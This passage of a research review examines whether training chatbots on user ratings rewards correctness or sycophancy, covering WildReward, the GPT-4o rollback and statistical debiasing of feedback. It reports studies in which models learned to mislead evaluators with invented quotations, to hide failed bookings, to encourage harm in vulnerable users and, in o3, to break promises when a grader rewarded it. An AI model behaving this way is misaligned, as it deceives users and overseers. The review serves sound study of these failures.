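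In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) argue that human feedback favours agreement less broadly than earlier work suggested. They point out that agreement isn't sycophantic if the user is right. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

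| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preferences don't teach flattery in general, but that a reward model could still learn a general link between agreement and reward from data in which most users are right.

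The figure of +23.4 is the most worrying for deployment feedback because it comes from Chatbot Arena, the only one of the three collections in which ordinary users vote on answers to their own prompts. The paid workers in HH-RLHF chose answers as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The conjecture predicts this pattern, but the collections also differ in their topics, instructions and models, and it is often debatable whether a moral claim is invalid.

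*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a similarly mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers validated the user's emotions more and used more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models at each stage of their training. After the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that removing biased ratings wouldn't remove sycophancy, but weaker evidence about what users' ratings do, because developers of open models often use AI systems to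 label preferences.

Labels from an AI system can have the same fault. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma model, which was following written principles that discourage sycophancy. The reward model still favoured sycophantic answers.

### A reward model that learned from complaints

The strongest evidence that users' feedback can teach correctness comes from *WildReward*, which describes a reward model trained on the WildChat conversations. The researchers, at Tsinghua University, had a language model sort users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They dropped the neutral ones and kept about 186,000 instances at the other four levels. The reward model learned to predict the probability that an answer's level $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

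$$1+P(y>1)+P(y>2)+P(y>3)$$

which is the expected level of the user's reaction. The researchers compared the 8-billion-parameter version with eight conventional reward models, some of them almost nine times as large.

| Test | WildReward 8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
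| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |

WildReward came first on the two tests most relevant to this question. One is PPE, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), which includes answers whose correctness can be verified. The other is the hard part of *RM-Bench* (2024), which measures whether a reward model still picks the correct answer when the wrong one has the more attractive style. *RM-Bench* found that even the best reward models of the time barely beat chance in that case. One of the 70-billion-parameter models in the comparison fell from 92.1 on the easy part to 54.0 on the hard part, whereas WildReward fell from 83.5 to 69.7. So WildReward seems to depend much less on style, which is the opposite of what the tone example suggests.

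One likely reason is that WildReward learned mostly from complaints. The researchers reclassified about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because they closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback. This enlarged the positive set by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positive instances out of 186,000, with complaints making up the rest. People who explain what is wrong with an answer have usually noticed a problem with it. Suppose that half of checkers complain about a wrong answer, and that 5% of other askers complain for some other reason. If checkers are 10% of askers, they send more than half of the complaints.

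Dropping the neutral messages also helps, because a user who accepts an answer and moves on doesn't count as approving of it. This would often exclude the warfarin user from the data. But the researchers count a relevant follow-up question as positive engagement, so "how many can I take a day?" could count as approval of the dangerous answer.

Some of the judgment came from the language model that sorted the messages. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request, and that model found and corrected 572 such cases. When the researchers left these corrections out, the smaller version of WildReward's score fell from 90% to 29% on prompts that a chatbot should refuse. The corrections affected fewer than one label in 300, so a reward model can be very sensitive to a small set of misleading complaints.

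WildReward's base model probably accounts for some of its performance too. It is Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama, Gemma and InternLM models behind the conventional reward models in the comparison. If a base model is already good at mathematics, it may need only a little feedback showing that users dislike wrong answers, because it can already identify them. A conventional reward model built on Qwen3 would have made a fairer comparison. But the feedback also contributed, because performance generally improved with more of it. With the amount of data held fixed, performance was also better when the data came from ten times as many users.

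### From checkable questions to the rest

Tests of correctness need questions with known answers, and many of these questions come from subjects such as mathematics and programming, where users can also catch mistakes. Whether WildReward would do as well on medical or legal advice depends on what it learned from the complaints.

The reward model may have learned a general rule, such as giving a low score to any answer that conflicts with what the base model learned in training. Complaints about broken code would then also lower the scores of false claims about a warfarin interaction, as long as the base model had learned about that interaction. Ratings from a few subjects where many users can check the answers could make the scores more accurate in all the others.

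But a reward model also takes the prompt as input, so it can learn different standards for different subjects. Feedback on programming answers would teach it that errors lead to complaints. In medicine, users would have thanked the chatbot for some wrong but reassuring answers, so the model could learn to reward reassurance there.

The researchers also used WildReward to train Llama 3.1 8B, and the results fit either explanation. The model's score rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on school mathematics problems, but only from 48.0% to 48.9% on MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training with a conventional reward model raised the MMLU Pro score to 50.3%. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2 (from 33.1% to 41.3%) and Arena Hard (from 55.7% to 63.5%), which the researchers treat as stand-ins for people's subjective judgments. But these differences may reveal little about the reward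 model, since this kind of training can't easily teach a chatbot new facts.

Researchers could test this directly by training one reward model on all the chat logs and another on the same logs without the medical conversations. Both models would then score pairs of answers to medical questions, each with a plain answer that specialists had labelled correct and a confident one they had labelled wrong. If the second model preferred the correct answer more often, the medical feedback would be doing more harm than good.

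## What happens when a model is trained to maximise such ratings?

A reward model that slightly overrates confident or agreeable answers does little harm until a developer trains a chatbot to score higher on it. After such training, approval rose in two experiments and two commercial products, but only one of the experiments produced figures on whether the answers also became more correct.

### More approval, no more right answers

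Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The oracle reward, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, which in their experiment is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is 1 if a person with limited time judges the answer correct. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is an automatic stand-in for the human reward. For the warfarin question, $R^*$ depends on pharmacology, $R^{\text{human}}$ on whether the user gives the answer a thumbs-up, and $R^{\text{train}}$ on a reward model's prediction of that rating.

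Training raises only $R^{\text{train}}$ directly. People will notice and object if it rises through a quirk of the reward model, such as high scores for repetitive text. But if it rises through a weakness that the reward model shares with people, $R^{\text{human}}$ will rise too, whether or not $R^*$ does. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would raise people's approval without raising correctness.

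The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and two possible answers. The model, a version of Llama 2, picked an answer and argued for it. An evaluator then had three minutes, with the passage at hand, to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. An evaluator had ten minutes to judge the program and could run it on test inputs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in a prepared set, which averaged 34 tests.

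For the reading task, $R^{\text{train}}$ was either a reward model trained on users' votes from Chatbot Arena or a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For programming there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The evaluators' verdicts correlated with true correctness at only 0.49.

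The evaluators were 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and ten students with experience in Python. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
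| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false approval figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

The first two columns of figures can also be used to work out which answers received the extra approval. Approving one more wrong answer raises both approval and errors, while approving one more right answer raises approval and lowers errors. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4. If correctness stayed exactly level, about 8.4 points of the extra approval went to wrong answers and 1 point to right ones. In programming, almost all of the extra approval went to wrong programs.

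Carelessness doesn't explain this. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, those in the reading task used their full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Even so, evaluators in the reading task ended up doing little better than chance, or worse.

Wen and colleagues also examined how RLHF changed the model's wrong answers. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss, and some began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and included invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8%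 of the full set. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set, but its evaluator rejected it after one test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on $R^*$ itself. Correctness rose, and false approval increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more persuasive.

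### A reward model that never saw the passage

But the reading experiment has a serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a passage without being given the passage. An appendix to the original paper lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

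The model in training usually lacked the information it needed, too. The code cut its input to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Under these conditions it could hardly have become more accurate, so almost the only way it could raise its score was to give better arguments.

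They then gave both models the full passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and they also had it reason before choosing an answer. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

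Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear whether false approval would still have risen. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. They also didn't retest the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the reward for this task depended on running real tests, so it contained some information about correctness.

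The original researchers reply in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they left the passage out on purpose, to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long text, and that developers with less computing power than the largest labs commonly cut texts short. Chandna and colleagues answer that a developer who wanted a useful model would treat both as bugs.

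The reading experiment is therefore a weak test of standard RLHF, but it is a reasonable model of ratings from people who can't check the answers. Someone who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen judges the reply without a pharmacology textbook, much as the reward model judged arguments without the passage. The original experiment suggests what happens when neither the reward model nor the model being trained has access to the truth. The corrected experiment shows that when both have access, a reward model trained on ordinary users' votes can push a model towards right answers.

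Most everyday questions to a current chatbot probably resemble the corrected experiment more than the original, because the chatbot and its reward model have both learned a lot about common drugs. Questions about obscure or disputed facts may be closer to the original. The corrected experiment also gave the reward model rather favourable conditions, since its prompt instructed the model to judge correctness and to distrust quotations that didn't match the story.

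### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were trying to judge correctness. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead used raters who simply reacted as users. These raters were simulated, because repeatedly giving real people a model that might encourage drug use or theft would be expensive and hard to justify.

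Williams and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training. In four kinds of situation, other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated thumbs down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with conversations from the new model.

| Situation | What won approval | What the model learned to do |
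|---|---|---|
| The user wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| The user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| The user asks about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

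The booking case is the most relevant to users who can't check, because the user couldn't see that the tool had failed. It closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides error messages. A real traveller would discover the lie when no ticket arrived, but by then the thumbs up could already be in the training data.

Not everyone would reward harmful advice, so in the first situation the researchers also made most of the simulated users sensible and described a small minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call these users gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

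A simple example with invented numbers shows how 2% of users could have this effect. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of others approve of a harmful answer, while 50% of vulnerable users and 80% of others approve of a sound one.

| Who gets the harmful answer? | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1=11.6\%$ |
| Nobody | $0.02\times0.5+0.98\times0.8=79.4\%$ |
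| Vulnerable users only | $0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.8=80.2\%$ |

If the model can't tell vulnerable users from others, the sound answer earns the highest average rating by a wide margin. If it can, the answer that maximises ratings from vulnerable users depends only on how they rate, and the size of their group matters only because training needs enough examples. A developer tracking overall approval would see it rise by less than a point and have no reason to suspect a problem. A chatbot that can tell pharmacists from patients could likewise learn to treat them differently if they rate answers differently.

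Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference when 2% of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to each round of training. This improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the data.

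The researchers had more success when they used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. But in the booking case, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success and instead taught it to discourage people from booking. The filter was worse at identifying that behaviour as harmful, and users would probably find it harder to detect than a missing ticket. When they asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who read the reasoning could easily mistake it for concern.

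The simulation shows that a model can quickly learn these strategies in training if feedback rewards them, even when it starts out well behaved. It can't show how often real users would reward them, because the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and language models decided what the users liked. Williams and colleagues call the third situation unrealistic because the simulated users who tried the harmful thing enjoyed it. Real messages may also contain fainter clues about who is vulnerable than a written character sketch does, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have plenty.

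### Training on hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports Meta's results from training on hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot could attach to responses. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses. The team preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

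They trained a reward model on a million responses, of which 10% had hearts, to predict whether a response would get one. A response without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it, liked it quietly or never finished reading it. What the reward model estimates is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{heart})=P(\text{reacts})\times P(\text{heart}\mid\text{reacts})$$

A response can score higher because more people like it, or because the people who like it are more likely to rate it. Survey statisticians treat differences in how likely people are to give a rating as a source of bias to remove, but here those differences became part of what the model was trained to maximise.

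The reward model's average scores for ten versions of the chatbot correlated closely (0.95) with the rate at which live users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on paid annotators' judgments, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

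| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. The 28% increase is statistically solid, but it means about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. It doesn't directly measure what users thought of the 99.9% of responses that got no heart.

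The trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also said goodbye more, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. In one example, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting with a goodbye. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, for instance to someone typing gibberish.

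Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. If this makes conversations shorter, users have fewer chances to say that something was wrong, and the company gets fewer complaints to learn from.

Han and colleagues do not report whether training made the models more or less factually accurate. Reading through the data, they found that people gave hearts to factual answers they perceived as correct, but that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. They concluded that the reward model was probably useful only for tone and style, and they recommend checking factuality separately. More errors could explain some of the drop in helpfulness, since annotators would mark down answers they knew to be wrong, but so could the early goodbyes.

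This is the clearest evidence from a real product that favourable reactions can carry very little usable information about correctness. Hearts may be an extreme case, because people seem to use them mainly to express warmth. A thumbs up or down could well tell us more about correctness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case, OpenAI trained a model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that reached all users on 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

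OpenAI trains such models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company hasn't published how much weight each reward gets. As an illustration, if the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, and the thumbs reward scores it two points above, the flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs reward has more than half the weight of the primary one.

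Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. These measures are close to what the new reward had trained the model to maximise. This resembles the situation Ziegler and colleagues warned about, in which the same group of people supplies both the training labels and the evaluation.

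Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-release test for. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It says that several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the training data, each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. It has not published a comparison in which the thumbs reward was the only difference. In the shorter account, from a few days earlier, OpenAI puts more of the blame on feedback, saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

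So the episode is good evidence that a flattering model can do well in tests with real users, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model flattering. It is even weaker evidence about the role of users' inability to check answers. Someone who is told that their poor business plan is brilliant may give a thumbs up because they can't tell that the plan is poor, or because they enjoy praise even when they suspect it is exaggerated. Raters who knew more about business would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. It's also unclear whether the model became less accurate, because OpenAI gave no figures for factual errors before and after the update.

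User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it concluded, two days after the release, that something had gone wrong. Users can easily recognise excessive praise after seeing it a few times. If the update had instead made the model slightly too confident about drug interactions, few users would have noticed, and OpenAI might have left it in place much longer.

### User signals after the rollback

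OpenAI kept using users' ratings, but said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good.

Seven months later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have asked for more use of such data. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that on 1 December he sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delaying other projects. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, adds that he wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism takes this to mean more engagement, with more sycophancy as a result. Altman may have meant that, but "better use" could also mean more careful use.

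The Journal's own article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes how OpenAI had used these signals to train GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". People involved in the training told the newspaper that the method was a large part of why users liked GPT-4o so much. But early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

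This matches the pattern in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where approval rose and correctness stayed level. The evidence is secondhand and includes no figures, but it suggests that training on even an enormous number of users' votes may leave a model's knowledge and reasoning roughly unchanged. Nothing in it suggests that the model got worse at science.

### Models that side with their grader

In all of these results, training made certain answers more likely because similar answers had scored well. This does not require the model to have any representation of the people who rate it. But a model could also learn to infer what its grader wants and supply it. Its behaviour would then change as soon as it inferred that the grader wanted something else.

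Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this idea to build a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, take two copies of a model and train them on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. For one copy, these documents describe an automatic grader that rewards a certain style of code, such as double quotation marks, and users who prefer single ones. For the other copy, the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so the models can't simply imitate them. Both copies then write code. If $R$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

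$$\text{logit}\,R(\text{grader: double, users: single})-\text{logit}\,R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where $\text{logit}\,R=\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive number means that the model tends to side with the grader against the users. The researchers made the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with EU law in place of the users.

They applied the test to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have affected every kind of conflict. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase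 was small or uncertain.

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log odds |
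|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly dishonest when it believed the opposite. In some cases it mentioned both the leaders' wishes and the grader's in its written reasoning, then followed the grader's.

In this training run, the grader was an automatic program, not a user. When a company trains on deployment feedback, the user is both the person the chatbot is supposed to help and, indirectly, its grader, and these roles can conflict. The warfarin user wants to avoid a dangerous bleed but gives a thumbs up to reassurance. A model that had learned to get high ratings might reassure them even if it had also learned that the combination is dangerous, so teaching it more pharmacology would not fix the problem.

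A model like this could also pass a test for sycophancy if it recognised the test and worked out what it rewarded. But Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which covered coding style and honesty. They suggest that in ordinary conversation the same model might follow rough rules about what satisfies users, without reasoning about a grader.

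## Can statistical correction remove the bias?

A company whose ratings come from an unrepresentative group of users can try to correct them before training a reward model. At best, the corrected ratings match those the company would have collected if every user had rated. Whether this makes the reward model better at recognising correct answers depends on who left the original ratings.

### Counting some ratings more than others

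The best-known correction is inverse-propensity weighting. If one user in fifty rates an answer, each rating counts as fifty, so that it also stands in for the 49 users who rated nothing. Let $p_i$ be the rating propensity for answer $i$, let $G_i$ be 1 if the user approves and 0 if not, and let $N$ be the number of answers given. The corrected approval rate is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i\text{ rated}}\frac{G_i}{p_i}$$

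Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, half on phones and half on laptops, and laptop users rate five times as often.

| Device | Answers | Ratings | Thumbs up | Each rating counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Laptop | 5,000 | 500 | 450 | 10 |

Of the 600 ratings, 510 are favourable, or 85%. The weighted count of favourable ratings is $60\times50+450\times10=7{,}500$ out of 10,000, or 75%. To train a reward model on these ratings, the company multiplies each rating's loss by its weight.

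The method works if phone users who rate have the same opinions, on average, as phone users who don't, and likewise for laptop users. The company also needs accurate propensities, and every kind of user must have some chance of leaving a rating. The method increases random error. If only two phone users had rated, each would have counted as 2,500.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to recommender systems, where people mostly rate things they like. One test used the LaunchCast data, in which listeners had rated songs in normal use and ten songs picked at random. Weighting the normal ratings cut the average squared error in predicting ratings of the random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. In another test, 290 online workers shopped for a coat in a simulated shop, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. Weighting cut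 the error in that test only from 1.20 to 1.09.

For the coats, Schnabel and colleagues estimated propensities from recorded facts, such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat. For the songs, they let the propensity depend on the listener's opinion, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{rates}\mid\text{approves})=\frac{P(\text{approves}\mid\text{rates})\,P(\text{rates})}{P(\text{approves})}$$

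The ratings supply every term on the right of the equation except the approval rate among all listeners, in the denominator. The paper estimates that rate from 5% of the ratings of random songs, set aside for this purpose. A chatbot company could estimate its own approval rate by asking a small random sample of users what they thought. In the earlier example, where 86% of the ratings were favourable but true approval was 80%, each thumbs down should count about one and a half times as much as each thumbs up.

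Weighting the ratings gives the company the right approval rate, but using the same two weights for every answer does not change how the answers rank. Weighting affects training only where rating habits differ between kinds of answers, so the company would need a sample large enough to measure those differences.

### When the reason for rating is hidden

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a second model, which predicts what each user thought of the answer, including users who rated nothing. The ratings then correct the predictions. With $\hat g_i$ for the predicted approval, $\hat p_i$ for the estimated propensity, and $R_i=1$ if the user rated, the estimate is

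$$\frac1N\sum_i\left(\hat g_i+\frac{R_i\,(G_i-\hat g_i)}{\hat p_i}\right)$$

Suppose the second model predicts 70% approval on both devices. Compared with the ratings, this is 10 points too high for phones and 20 points too low for laptops. With the right propensities, the average correction is +5 points, which gives 75% again. If the propensities were wrong but the predictions were right (60% for phones and 90% for laptops), the corrections would average zero on each device and the estimate would still be 75%. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the estimate is unbiased if either the propensity model or the prediction model is accurate.

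But the same missing information can make both models fail. If annoyed phone users rate more often than contented ones, and the company's records don't distinguish the two groups, the propensities will be wrong, and so will predictions learned from the ratings.

The economist James Heckman developed a method for this situation in the 1970s. One of its first uses was to estimate the wages that women outside the labour force could have earned, when data on wages covered only women who worked. The method treats willingness to rate as a hidden quantity that may be correlated with opinion. If both follow a bell curve, then

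$$\text{average opinion of raters}=\text{average opinion of everyone}+\eta\,\sigma\,\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

where $\eta$ is the correlation, $\sigma$ is the spread of opinions, $\Phi(t)$ is the share of people who rate, and $\phi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at that point. To estimate $\eta$ reliably, the company needs something that changes how many people rate without changing what they think of the answer.

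For example, it could show a more prominent rating button to users picked at random. Suppose 1% of users rate when shown the ordinary button, and 70% of them approve, while 5% rate when shown the prominent one, and 78% of them approve. The extra raters must then have approved about 80% of the time, so the users who need no prompting are unusually critical. But 95% of users still don't rate even with the prominent button, and the estimate of their approval depends on the bell curve being the right shape.

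*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows how much depends on such outside information. The method, developed at Cisco, sorts a chatbot's conversations into topics, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and averages the results, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. The counts of thumbs up and thumbs down supply only two numbers per topic, but each topic has three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, how often satisfied users click, and how often dissatisfied users click.

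Suppose 1% of answers on some topic get a thumbs up and 1% get a thumbs down. We would see exactly these rates if half the users were satisfied and everyone clicked 2% of the time. We would also see them if 80% were satisfied, and satisfied users clicked 1.25% of the time while dissatisfied users clicked 5% of the time.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method on simulated clicks, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. With only vague assumptions about click rates, their estimates missed the true satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 points. With rough but informative assumptions, they missed by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the uncorrected ratings. They say an operator can get the information needed for such assumptions from the feedback channel, without checking any answers. But the channel shows only how many people click, and to work out the click rate among satisfied users, the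 operator must know or assume how many users are satisfied.

### Misleading clicks

*CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes that corrects for two problems. Users sometimes give feedback that doesn't match their true preference, and they give more feedback on answers they feel strongly about. For the first problem, the method replaces the ordinary loss with one that allows for mistaken feedback. For the second, it weights each example by the inverse of its propensity, which is the probability that a user gives feedback on it.

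Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CausalRM, had earlier combined the same two steps for recommender systems. Let $a$ be the chance that someone who likes an item gives it a negative rating, and $b$ the chance that someone who dislikes it gives a positive one. The loss for a positive rating becomes

$$\frac{(1-b)\,\ell(\text{up})-a\,\ell(\text{down})}{1-a-b}$$

where $\ell(\text{up})$ and $\ell(\text{down})$ are the ordinary losses for a positive and a negative rating. The loss for a negative rating swaps the roles of $a$ and $b$, and of up and down. If $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 10%, each thumbs up counts as 1.29 thumbs up minus 0.29 of a thumbs down. Over many ratings, these adjustments cancel the mistakes.

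To estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ratings alone, Li and colleagues assume that the data include at least one case that is certain to be truly liked and at least one that is certain to be truly disliked. Any disapproval of the first or approval of the second must then be a mistake. In a simulation with film ratings, an ordinary doubly robust estimate of a recommender's prediction error was off by 9% to 22%. Also correcting for mistaken ratings reduced this to 4.5% to 11% with estimated values of $a$ and $b$, and to 1% to 4% with the true values.

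In this framework, a mistake is a rating that doesn't match what the user wanted to express, such as a misclick. The warfarin user's thumbs up is therefore no mistake, because they really did like the answer. A company could instead define the truth as correctness and treat every false approval as a mistake. If $q$ is the chance that an answer is correct, the approval rate would be

$$b+(1-a-b)\,q$$

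But the corrected value rises with $q$ as long as $a+b<1$, so correcting for fixed error rates spreads the scores out without changing the order of the answers. In the earlier example with 10% checkers, the confident wrong answer would still rank above the plain right one. To reverse the order, the company would have to know that people wrongly approve of confident answers more often than plain ones, which it can't learn without knowing which answers are wrong.

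Wang, Pan and colleagues report that CausalRM improved results by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and by 32.7% on HarmBench. Both benchmarks test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, so they show little about whether its answers are true.

### What does it mean if nobody copies an answer?

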